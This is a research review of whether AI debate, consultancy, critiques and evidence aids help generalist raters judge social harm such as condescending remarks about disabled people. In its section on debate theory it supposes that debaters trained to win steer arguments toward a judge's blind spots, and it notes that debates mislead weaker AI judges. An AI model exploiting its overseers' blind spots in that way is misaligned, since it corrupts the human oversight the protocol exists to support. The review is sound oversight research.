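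In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 participants in total. They asked about technologies that people were unlikely to know well, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Participants first said what they believed in general, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded research into them and then gave up.

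Next, she read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and chose again. The debaters knew far more about the subject than she did, although no text was hidden from her.

In the main debate result, the accuracy of 92 people rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Another 80 people questioned a consultant. Their accuracy did not change reliably, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100.

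The debate group would have improved a little even by changing answers at random, because it began below 50 per cent. A quarter of the group changed their answers. If right and wrong answers had been equally likely to change, accuracy would have become

0.413 × 0.75 + 0.587 × 0.25 ≈ 0.46

The actual figure was much higher, because 19 people switched to the right answer and only four switched away from it. The next table compares these changes with those in Rahman and colleagues' study.

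| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman: debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman: consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro: debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro: consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate did not correct a larger share of wrong answers than consultancy did in either study, even though the second study had different questions, newer models and judges who each saw only one debate.

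The size of the improvement is less certain. Two more of Carro and colleagues' groups read a debate before a discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent in one and from 50.5 to 54.3 per cent in the other, but neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 per cent. Debate led them to correct 35 per cent of their wrong answers and to abandon 16 per cent of their right ones.

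Among the 45 people in the main debate group who held the false general belief, and so most needed correcting, accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent. The increase was large but not statistically significant on its own, and they still did worse than chance. They held their beliefs weakly, because Carro and colleagues had chosen topics that few people know or care much about. A rater's view of what counts as an insult may be harder to change.

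### Votes and panels

Carro and colleagues also tried Irving and colleagues' two suggestions, majority votes and extra weight for better judges. They grouped 216 people who had already read debates into 72 panels of three and combined their existing answers. A majority vote was right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the person's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it, the best result with human judges.

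Much of this gain is an arithmetic effect of majority voting, which magnifies whichever way the members lean. The 216 individuals improved by 13 points on average. If they went from 47 to 60 per cent correct, for example, majority votes in groups of three would go from about 45 to 65 per cent correct, assuming members judged independently. Weighting votes by confidence added little. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in 47 of the 72 groups and the simple majority in 45.

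Letting people talk to each other after the debate did not help either. In the human-only groups, accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after.

Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. When the judges had no instructions about what to believe, reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this may be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, a drop too large to be due to chance. Some of these models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate but could still be misled by it.

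Carro and colleagues then formed panels of AI judges and told some judges to hold the true general belief and others the false one. The judges read a debate, gave an answer and discussed it over three rounds. In uniform panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels mixed several models with different personal backgrounds. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answers during the discussion.

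| Panel | Correct minority gave way | Mistaken minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, three judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Uniform, seven judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Diverse, three judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Diverse, seven judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In three-judge panels, this happened even though correct minorities were more confident than incorrect ones. In diverse panels, outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were wrong, although the difference from uniform panels was statistically clear only with seven judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent but did not improve that of uniform ones.

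The models were told what to believe, and the result for the uniform panels may be because Claude Sonnet 4 followed instructions to hold false beliefs more rigidly than other models did. The diverse panels differed in both model and invented background, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. Nobody has shown that human panels follow the same pattern, but the finding adds to the worry that affected raters will give way when generalists outnumber them.

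### Questions with a known answer

Every question in these experiments had a factual answer that the researchers set in advance. Rahman and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, and Michael and colleagues warn that debate may work differently on political and ethical issues. Carro and colleagues left out subjective questions because a judge who changes her mind about such a question has not necessarily improved her judgement.

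The answer key matters because judges can also change their minds for bad reasons. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. Persuasive presentation moved their verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

The experiments therefore bear only on the factual part of a dispute about harm. Some of the facts in such a dispute could have an answer key too. For example, a survey could find what share of blind people object to the compliment on fashion sense, and a researcher could then check whether a debate brings generalists' estimates closer to that share.

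The debaters would have a harder job than those who argued about science fiction stories, because they would have no text to draw verified quotes from. They could cite what blind people have written about similar remarks, but each side could pick the testimony that suited it, and the judge might not know how typical it was. Even a perfect estimate would not resolve disagreements about standards, and none of these experiments tested such disagreements.

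## Can debate decide whether something is harmful?

A debate may help a judge with the factual part of a dispute about harm, but her verdict can still depend on her own standard of what counts as harmful. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people judged debates about social harm and researchers compared their verdicts with those of the people affected. The arguments for and against using debate for judging harm therefore rest mostly on theory and on debates between models.

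### A debate about a compliment

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate the remark "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see". Alice argues that it is harmful, and Bob argues that it isn't. The judge is a generalist who took the remark as an ordinary compliment. In Phutane and colleagues' study, disabled raters gave it a mean toxicity score of 8.40 out of 10, and Gemini gave it 2.60. The table sorts the claims that Alice and Bob might make.

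| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "Even though" implies that the speaker expected a blind person to dress badly. | Choosing clothes one can't see is hard, so the speaker is praising a real skill. |
| Likely effect | Blind people hear such remarks often, and the remarks wear them down. | One friendly remark does little damage, and some people would enjoy it. |
| Standard | Condescension is harmful even if the speaker means well. | A kindly meant remark that causes mild annoyance is not harmful. |

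To support her claim about meaning, Alice could cite *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), which lists excessive praise for ordinary tasks as a form of subtle ableism because it implies low expectations. Bob could reply that matching colours without seeing them is not an ordinary task. Researchers could test her claim by showing some people the whole remark and others only "Wow, your fashion sense is amazing", then asking both groups how well the speaker had expected the person to dress. If those who saw the whole remark reported lower expectations, Alice would be right about the implication.

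The claims about effects are harder to check. *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (2026) cites research linking ableist microaggressions (small everyday slights, often unintended) to anxiety, depression and burnout. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* cites studies in which disabled people reported distress and censored themselves online, though those studies also covered open abuse. Bob could answer that people who are already depressed may notice more slights, and that this research does not measure the effect of a single compliment. Studies that follow the same people over time would help address his first objection. His second is partly about standards, because the judge has to decide whether to blame one remark for its small share of the damage that hundreds of remarks do together.

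Disabled people themselves disagree about whether the speaker's intent matters. One participant in Phutane and colleagues' study held that a remark can be ableist whatever the speaker intended. Another thought that a question is not offensive if the person asking sincerely wants to understand. A survey could show how many people hold each view, but it can't show which view is right.

The verdict can therefore depend on the judge's threshold for harm. Suppose two judges initially guess that 20 per cent of blind people would find the compliment demeaning, and the debate correctly persuades both that the figure is 60 per cent. If the first judge calls a remark harmful when half the people concerned would mind it, and the second requires 80 per cent, only the first changes her verdict, although both have learned the same amount. An experimenter who recorded only verdicts would conclude that the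 debate had failed to inform the second judge.

Alice can still argue about the threshold. She might ask whether the judge would accept "You're very logical for a woman", and if not, what the difference is. Disabled participants in Phutane and colleagues' study often made such comparisons with racism and sexism. If the judge finds that she has applied two standards, she has a reason to reconsider, but she can restore consistency as easily by excusing both remarks as by condemning both.

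### What the theory assumes about the judge

Theorists model the human judge as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. When debaters break a hard question, such as a count of prime numbers, into easier ones, the honest debater can be expected to win under suitable rules if the judge answers most of the easier ones correctly.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, explain how a few answers can be enough to test a large claim. Their example counts research papers, but testimony works the same way. Suppose everyone agrees to call the compliment demeaning if most of 99 blind people find it so. Alice says that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random for the judge to check, and his chance of picking a false one is at least

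17 / 66 ≈ 0.26

Ten such checks would expose her about 95 per cent of the time. If she had claimed a bare majority of 50, her conclusion could depend on a single false claim, and each check would have only a 2 per cent chance of finding it. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Bob can therefore win by showing that Alice's case depends too heavily on a few answers.

All this assumes that the judge understands the testimony. If she occasionally misreads it at random, asking her again will correct the error. But if she always dismisses a blind person who objects to a compliment as oversensitive, she will reject Alice's true claims about that harm every time, and training may teach Bob to steer debates towards those claims. AISI lists moral blind spots as a possible source of such systematic errors.

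Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study a protocol that uses only one AI system and faces the same problem. They can guarantee its result if a small share of wrong human answers would not change it. To meet this condition, they suggest rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer of several people. Rephrasing might help a judge who was looking for rudeness and had not thought about stereotypes. A majority vote will not help if most of the people asked also overlook stereotypes.

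One proposed fix builds the judge's mistakes into the rules of the debate. It assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a small share of questions, ε, though nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob first chooses a rule that selects at most a share ε of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches one of these questions, he may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that still holds up with up to a share ε of the judge's answers wrong.

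Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 questions the judge might face concern condescension towards disabled people, and that she gets all 10 wrong and the rest right. Her error rate is 1 per cent, so the assumption holds if ε is 2 per cent.

Alice now argues that the compliment is harmless, relying on the judge's answer that it isn't condescending. Bob's rule covers the ten questions about condescension, so he replaces that answer and Alice loses. The repair stops her from using the judge's blind spot to get a harmful remark approved.

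But Alice also loses if she claims the compliment is harmful, because her argument again depends on whether it is condescending. The judge gets that question wrong, and Bob could overrule even a correct answer. The protocol has now rejected both claims, which is safer than confidently approving the remark but leaves open whether it is harmful. A developer could send such cases to affected raters. Alice could also look for an argument that avoids the blind spot, such as survey results that the judge only has to read correctly.

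The error rate also depends on which questions are counted. Debaters trained to win may keep returning to questions that the judge gets wrong, so a judge who errs on 1 per cent of questions about ordinary posts might err on a third of those that come up in debates about disability. In that case, a limit of 2 per cent is too low if ε refers to the questions that come up in debates. If ε refers to questions about ordinary posts, Bob's rule may cover nearly everything in a debate about disability, which would leave Alice unable to prove anything.

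To choose ε, a researcher needs to compare the judge's answers with better ones. For social harm, these could come from a panel of affected raters or professionals. The judge's error rate may be too high for the repair to work, since the generalists in Chi and colleagues' study missed 40 per cent of the endorsements that both experts had found.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats the judge as a black box can use substantially fewer steps than theirs. They conclude that further progress requires assumptions about how people judge. Researchers already know something about how people judge social harm. Generalists often underrate the harm in remarks that sound kind and object too readily to posts that merely mention certain groups. A protocol could send questions about such remarks and posts to affected raters and leave the rest to generalists, which would be more practical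 than guarding against errors everywhere.

### Debates between AI models

In four recent studies, models were both the debaters and the judges. Only one study had reference judgements, and those did not come from people affected by the harm.

In that study, *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Lin, Shen and colleagues collected 11,100 replies that models had given to harmful requests, most of them disguised to get past the models' safeguards. One copy of the small model Qwen3-14B criticised each reply, another defended it and a third decided how unsafe it was. The table shows their agreement with human labels, measured by kappa.

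| Rounds of debate | Kappa |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 |
| 1 | 0.696 |
| 2 | 0.714 |
| 3 | 0.733 |
| 4 | 0.726 |
| 5 | 0.722 |

About three-quarters of the improvement came from the first round. With three rounds, the small model nearly matched the score of the larger GPT-4o judging alone (0.759), at less than half the cost. Debate used over three times as much computation as the version without it, so some of the gain may have come from the extra computation. However, a rival system that also used several copies of Qwen3-14B, at about the same cost, scored only 0.555.

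The labels came from the research team's own annotators, who followed a shared guide and scored whether a reply would materially help someone do harm. Recognising usable instructions for a crime is a different task from recognising condescension. The system also chose five aspects of safety to discuss before each debate, and Lin and colleagues warn that the system may miss new kinds of harm outside those aspects. A debate about the compliment could easily cover violence, privacy and illegal activity without mentioning stereotypes.

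In the studies where questions had no right answer, the verdicts often depended on how the debate was organised. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, gave models 1,000 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers decide who is to blame. They chose conflicts that readers disagreed on most and ran more than 30,000 debates. The models discussed each case until they agreed or reached the end of the fourth round.

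When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered at the same time, they gave the same first verdict in 66 per cent of cases. When Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 could see its verdict, they agreed at once nearly 90 per cent of the time. With the order reversed, they agreed at once only about 40 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3 per cent of cases when the models answered simultaneously, but it readily followed a model that had already answered. A developer who used such debates to decide whether the user or her sister was to blame could get a different verdict by changing the order of the models. Nobody asked the people in these conflicts for their views, so the study does not show which order gave better verdicts.

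Models can also express disagreement without changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 questions from international opinion surveys. Instructions to be friendly or hostile strongly affected how much agreement the models reported, but 92 to 97 per cent of their final answers matched their initial ones. When Qian secretly told one model to oppose the other's argument, the other model changed its answer in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.4 per cent in ordinary debates.

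When models did change their positions, they often did so after a real concession. In one case, a model switched after its partner pointed out how people would ordinarily read the survey question, which it had not considered. Qian suggests that such exchanges are rare because models given the same prompt tend to know the same things, and recommends giving them different information. In a debate about harm, one debater could have testimony from affected people that the other lacks. The survey questions had no right answers, so Qian measured only whether models changed their positions.

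A debater's own opinion may also affect how persuasive it is. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They kept 145 questions on which every model's answers stayed stable when the wording changed. The models then debated both sides before an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they defended their own view. But when another model compared individual arguments, it rated the ones that went against the debater's view as clearer and more relevant.

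The researchers take the first result as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The result is less reassuring for social harm, because a sincere model can be wrong. If both debaters privately consider the compliment harmless, the one that has to call it harmful may argue less persuasively. The debate would then favour the models' shared opinion over that of the people affected.

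The judge's opinion may also have mattered more than the arguments. Across 24 judgements of each question, with different debaters and the order of arguments swapped, the judge chose the same side 84.5 per cent of the time on average. A judge choosing at random would average about 58 per cent. This could be because one side usually had the better case or because the judge had already decided, and without a right answer we can't tell which.

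### Why an opponent might help

The best argument for debate is that an opponent can point out a harm nobody was looking for. A rater who checks for insults and threats will find neither in the compliment, but Alice wins by finding whatever is wrong with it. Recognising a problem that someone has pointed out may also be much easier than noticing it unprompted.

Phutane and colleagues' collection includes the comment "You can't have light-sensitive migraines if you're blind". A disabled participant explained that many legally blind people still have some sight. Without knowing this, many sighted people might accept the comment as reasonable, if blunt. The fact takes seconds to understand, and a generalist who learns it can see why someone with such migraines would resent the comment.

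Bob is useful too, because he can defend harmless remarks that a generalist or a model would flag, such as the comment explaining why a word is a slur.

Debate also fails if neither debater knows what affected people know. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) reports that three Indian language models dismissed the comment "You should learn to be happy for other people", addressed to a disabled person, as neutral or generic. A disabled participant objected that it assumes people born with a disability go around hating others. If Alice doesn't recognise that assumption, Bob has no reason to mention it, and the judge will hear two confident arguments that don't address it.

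Models sometimes reach the right verdict but can't explain it. In the same study, some models flagged a comment telling a visually impaired person not to make art, but their explanations did not mention that many visually impaired people have some sight. Disabled participants in Phutane and colleagues' study found AI explanations of ableism generic and judgemental, and one called them "condemnation with no explanation". A generalist who saw nothing wrong with a comment is unlikely to change her mind just because a debater tells her that it perpetuates stigma. These studies used older models, and newer ones may explain such harms better.

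Giving the debaters testimony would supply some of the missing knowledge, but they would still choose what to quote. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debate can leave the judge with a misleading interpretation even if every statement in it is accurate.

### A test of debates about harm

A fair test could start with remarks that affected people largely agree about. Researchers would show each remark to ten members of the group it concerns and keep it if at least nine gave the same verdict. If the group were evenly divided, at least nine of the ten would agree only about 2 per cent of the time. Phutane and colleagues' collection is a useful starting point because 113 of its 175 ableist comments are subtler and apparently unintended. But it has few harmless comments, and researchers would need many more that sound harmful but are not, such as a disabled person's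 joke about herself.

The judges would be generalists. Each would read a remark and give a verdict, then receive one of five kinds of help before giving another:

- nothing except time to think again
- plain information, such as facts about low vision and a range of testimony about similar remarks
- a consultant with the same information, who argues for a randomly chosen side
- a debate between two systems with the same information
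- a debate between two systems that have to rely on what they already know

The texts should be about equally long, and none should reveal the panel's verdict. Each judge would answer three questions before and after getting help: what the speaker seems to assume, what share of the group would object, and whether she herself considers the remark harmful. The researchers could check her estimate of objections against a larger survey of the group. They would also ask what share would have to object before she called a remark harmful.

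Different results would support different sides of the argument.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Debate with testimony corrects more missed harms than plain information, without more false alarms | The exchange of arguments helps |
| Plain information does equally well | Judges lacked facts and did not need an opponent |
| Only debates with testimony help | The models lack the community's knowledge |
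| Judges estimate objections better but keep their verdicts | They apply a different standard |
| Judges flag more harmful and harmless remarks alike | The debate has made them more suspicious |

Such a test would need many people. Suppose people reach the correct verdict 60 per cent of the time with plain information and 70 per cent of the time with debate. If each person judges one remark, the researchers would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, or 1,800 for all five groups. Each person could judge several remarks, but their verdicts would not be independent, and seeing one debate might change how they read the next remark.

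That last effect is worth measuring separately, because a judge who has understood the assumption behind the compliment should recognise it elsewhere. In Carro and colleagues' experiments on unfamiliar technology, 89 people read a debate and then answered a related question that it had not covered. They were right 58 per cent of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. A test on harm could follow the debate about the compliment with "You're so articulate for a deaf person" and a sincere compliment that makes no such assumption. A judge who flagged only the remark about deafness would probably have learned what to look for.

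The researchers should also record how confident each judge is. In Carro and colleagues' factual debates, final verdicts were right 61 per cent of the time overall and 74 per cent when the judge's confidence was at least 75 out of 100. If confident verdicts about harm were also more accurate, a developer could accept them and send the others to affected raters. But judges may be confidently wrong about remarks that sound kind, so the researchers would have to check verdicts on those remarks separately.

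## Do AI critiques help raters notice harm?

A critique is simpler than a debate because one AI system comments and no opponent answers. Critiques have helped people find more flaws in summaries, and highlighted keywords may have helped Google's moderators enforce the company's rules. It is less clear whether such help would let generalists see social harm. A rater who flags a reply after reading a critique may have understood the problem or may simply have trusted the AI.

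### The first experiment

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI language models to criticise summaries. They assumed that checking a criticism is easier than thinking of it, just as confirming a bug in a program is easier than finding one. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting was a video game.

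Paid raters listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight AI critiques, which they could adopt with a click, edit or ignore. Raters with critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws. Most of the extra flaws were minor omissions, but raters also found more serious errors. When the model that wrote the critiques had also written the summaries, raters working alone found flaws in 54 per cent of them, and raters with critiques found flaws in 78 per cent.

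Some of the extra criticism could have been wrong, so the researchers also used summaries in which people had planted a hard-to-spot flaw. Raters found the planted flaw 27 per cent of the time without critiques and 45 per cent of the time with them. The people who wrote these summaries considered 73 per cent of all the raters' criticisms valid when raters worked without critiques and 71 per cent when they had them.

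Assisted raters made more criticisms, so they also made more mistaken ones. The published averages imply about 0.34 extra valid criticisms and 0.16 extra invalid ones per summary, or roughly one invalid criticism for every two valid ones. That error rate is tolerable for summaries, where an unfair complaint about a missing detail does little damage, but wrongly calling a remark demeaning could get a harmless post removed.

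Raters adopted most of their extra criticisms directly from the model and edited only 15 per cent of those they adopted. They may have checked the rest and found nothing to change. But raters were told to read only as much of the text as they needed, so some may have accepted a plausible critique without checking it against the text.

The model had learned to write critiques from the same pool of raters it was now helping, so it mostly drew their attention to flaws that people like them could already recognise, and added less to their knowledge. A model that learned about harm from generalists' comments would seldom point out what "even though" implies about blind people, because few generalists would have written about it. To do so, it would need to learn from people who notice the implication.

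Saunders and colleagues also compared models' ability to detect flawed answers with their ability to explain the flaws. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but there was no clear sign that the gap between detection and explanation was narrowing. A model with the same weakness might correctly give a remark a high score for ableism without giving the rater a reason she could check. These models date from 2022, and current ones write far better explanations.

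### Highlighted words in a moderation queue

The closest field evidence on harm comes from a Google pilot described in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*. Its raters reviewed posts that users had reported under more than 20 policies. About 90 per cent of such reports are unfounded. A language model highlighted for raters the words in each post that seemed to break a rule.

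The researchers compared two weeks of ratings made with highlights to the same raters' previous two weeks without them. Each period covered just over 500 posts. Recall, or sensitivity, rose by 9 percentage points, and precision, the share of flagged posts that break a rule, rose by 11. Raters took about as long as before.

The rise in both precision and recall is encouraging, because raters who just become more suspicious usually gain recall and lose precision. The raters were probably not copying the model either. To keep its instructions short, the team had simplified the policies so that the model would flag too much. For example, a rule against stereotyping people by race might become a rule against mentioning race at all. In a related trial, the model caught 95 per cent of violations but passed only 41.5 per cent of the queue as harmless. If a tenth of the posts broke a rule, only about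 one in six flagged posts did, so raters who copied such a model would have very low precision.

However, the raters had chosen to use the highlights, and volunteers may be unusually keen to make a new tool work. No group worked without highlights during the same two weeks, so practice or a change in the posts could explain some of the improvement. Google's existing quality checks measured whether verdicts were correct under written policy. If that policy did not cover condescending compliments, a rater could improve on this measure and still approve all of them.

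Highlights also help only a rater who knows why the words matter. In a separate part of the study, the model flagged a comment that consisted of "nice", a thumbs-up and "88", a number that neo-Nazis use as a code. The human reviewer had apparently missed it. Highlighting "88" would be enough for a rater who knew the code but had read too quickly, while a rater who didn't know it would have to look it up or guess that the highlight marked something harmful. The model also missed a comment containing a likely slur that the human reviewer caught.

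### How suggestions change the labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how far raters follow an AI's suggestions when there is no clear right answer. Their 410 participants read excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston and marked the themes in each, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Like judging harm, this task requires interpretation, and unaided raters often disagreed.

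In the main experiment, some raters saw GPT-4's suggested labels as plain text, some saw them with a note that they came from AI, and some saw the labels already highlighted on the form. Five people judged each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The table compares raters who had no suggestions with those who did.

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
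| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five raters chose | 8% | 28–38% |

Raters who saw suggestions were no faster than those who didn't, although they spent some of their time answering an extra question about the suggestions. They felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the other raters. They were no less receptive to the suggestions when told that they came from AI.

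The majority vote magnified the shift. If all the suggested labels were equally plausible and raters judged independently, the change in the middle row would require each rater's chance of choosing a suggested label to rise only from about 45 to 70 per cent. A moderate influence on individual raters can therefore decide most of a panel's verdicts.

The suggestions also made the model look much more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall:

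F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a scale where 1 is a perfect score, the same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided raters and 0.79 against those of raters who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as plain text. One theme, that people based their vaccine decisions on data, appeared 4 times in the unaided labels and 19 times in the assisted ones, so a researcher could also have drawn a different conclusion about the community from the assisted labels.

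The assisted labels weren't necessarily worse. With 20 labels to choose from, people may have overlooked some that GPT-4 was right to suggest. Without a better standard, we can't tell how much of the shift corrected mistakes. But if a developer lets affected raters see a model's opinion before they give their own, their verdicts are no longer an independent reference judgement for that model. The raters will also agree with each other more, which may make their verdicts look more reliable than they are.

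### Evidence without a verdict

Raters might rely on an AI less blindly if they saw the evidence it found but not its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their raters judged whether sentences from a chatbot's answers were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, chose quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict and a confidence level.

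The fact-checker was right on 87.7 per cent of the full set of 1,918 sentences, and the average rater on 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least sure, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for a majority vote of unaided raters. The researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output and looked at the results for these 280 sentences.

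The only help that raised accuracy overall was a list of search results with selected quotations from web pages. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw the quotations were correct 79.3 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they did about as well as unaided raters (64.0 per cent compared with 61.5 per cent). Search results without the quotations made no difference, so choosing the relevant passages helped.

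Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdicts did better still when the fact-checker was right, at 86 per cent. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help. A verdict with a confidence score had a similar effect even without the reasoning. Another group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate. This avoided the drop in performance but also removed the improvement, and some raters may have ignored both sides.

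A verdict can still be the better choice if the AI is usually right. Compared with no help, the full output added about 15 points when the fact-checker was right, and quotations added 8. Suppose the full output costs 20 points when the fact-checker is wrong (an invented figure), while quotations still add 2.5. If the fact-checker is right on a share a of the sentences, the full output is better when

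15a − 20(1 − a) > 8a + 2.5(1 − a)

which means when a is above about 76 per cent. It was right on only 60.5 per cent of these sentences. A developer who wants to choose the right kind of help for judging harm would need to know how often the model is right about harm, and that depends on whose judgement counts.

Quotations also stopped helping on the difficult sentences as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, and the full output with confidence scores made raters less accurate. Practice alone produced a gain nearly as large as those in Google's moderation pilot, though Google's raters presumably had less left to learn.

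### What would count as evidence of harm?

Jain and colleagues could show raters an exact quotation from a web page so that raters could check whether it supported a claim. A claim that a remark is demeaning needs other kinds of evidence. The most useful are probably examples of how people use the words, testimony from those affected and studies of what happens to them.

Seeing how people use a phrase can help a rater work out what a remark means. For "88", a short entry from a guide to extremist codes and a few real examples would be enough. For the compliment about fashion sense, an assistant could show other sentences built the same way, such as "She's good at maths even though she's a girl". The rater could then recognise the pattern without being told that the remark is ableist. But a particular speaker may not mean what people generally mean by a phrase.

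She can learn from testimony how people take such remarks. It has to come from real people, because a language model can easily invent a convincing complaint. It also has to show how common the reaction is. Suppose 60 per cent of blind people would mind the compliment, and the assistant shows the rater the opinions of five blind people chosen at random. There is about a one-in-three chance that most of the five would not mind it, which would give her the wrong impression of the majority view. A survey figure alongside the quotations would correct that impression, but someone would first have to run the survey.

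Outcome studies compare groups of people, so their results are more useful in raters' guidelines than beside individual replies. For example, a guideline could cite Ibrahim and colleagues' trial of sycophantic chatbots as a reason for raters to look more closely at replies that take the user's side.

Like a debater, an assistant can influence the rater's verdict by choosing what to quote. In the fact-checking study, quotations did no harm even when the fact-checker's conclusion was wrong, perhaps because the pages it found often contained the right answer. An assistant that sees nothing wrong with a compliment may not search for objections, and the rater would then read only favourable opinions. Always searching for both favourable and critical opinions would reduce this risk.

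Explanations can make people rely on AI too much, especially when the explanations are hard to verify, according to research cited in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), an experiment on AI help for people who report illegal content under European law. The paper describes an alternative that sets out the arguments, the legal elements and the relevant evidence without recommending an outcome. Similarly, an AI that helps raters judge harm could list what would have to be true for the compliment to be demeaning, such as that the speaker expected less of the person because she is blind.

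### What disabled readers thought of AI explanations

A generalist should be able to learn things from an explanation that they could not learn from a score. Phutane and colleagues asked 40 disabled people to assess 100 AI explanations of ableism, written by four models about 25 of the comments in the researchers' collection. Participants did not clearly prefer any one model's explanations. They liked some for being brief and for recognising common kinds of ableism, but had three main complaints.

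Many AI explanations were too general. One comment said that someone with dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers, would not succeed in science or engineering. GPT-4 explained that the comment discourages her and reinforces stereotypes, which a participant called "really generic". A disabled person explained that the comment ignores the support that could help her, and that plenty of people with dyscalculia succeed in these fields. A generalist rater could check whether such people succeed, but could only accept or reject GPT-4's explanation because it gave no specific fact to check.

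Some explanations were wrong, or at least missed the point. Asked about the comment "Are you sure you're not just doing this for attention?", Claude wrote that it suggests people invent disabilities for social gain. A participant found "social gain" vague and said the comment basically calls someone a liar. Llama often began by calling a comment "not ableist, but potentially condescending", which annoyed people who thought the condescension was what made it ableist.

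Others were condescending themselves. Gemini called a prayer for God to take away someone's wheelchair "extremely malicious". A disabled participant suggested instead that people who say this may not realise that someone can need a wheelchair permanently. The speaker could learn something from her explanation, and it allows for good intentions. A generalist who had said something similar out of kindness would probably dismiss Gemini's accusation, even though the comment really was hurtful.

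Length may account for some of the difference. Disabled people's explanations averaged 35 words and GPT-4's only 12, although Gemini's were nearly as long as the disabled people's. The survey also asked participants to suggest improvements, which invites criticism. All the readers were disabled and already knew the subject, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations would teach anyone else.

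A later study, *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, had a more favourable result. The researchers had GPT-4o write seven short stories about disabled people at work, and 110 disabled participants marked ableist phrases, explained them and suggested corrections. The researchers merged the participants' comments into one set for each story and had GPT-4o write another. Another 106 disabled people then rated both sets, believing that AI had written both.

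These readers agreed equally often with the two sets of comments, about 72 per cent of the time. But 43.9 per cent preferred GPT-4o's set overall, 23.4 per cent preferred the set from disabled people, and the rest had no preference. They found GPT-4o's comments clearer and more consistent. They found the disabled people's comments more thorough and closer to real experience, but also wordy, and the corrections in that set did not always match the explanations.

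The comparison put the human comments at a disadvantage. They were merged from many people's writing, so some inconsistency was inevitable. The original commenters also had instructions to write in an objective tone, like a spell checker, and to leave out personal examples, which were among the things participants in the earlier study had found lacking in AI explanations. The result shows that GPT-4o could write competent notes about ableism, but not that disabled people explain ableism less well than it does.

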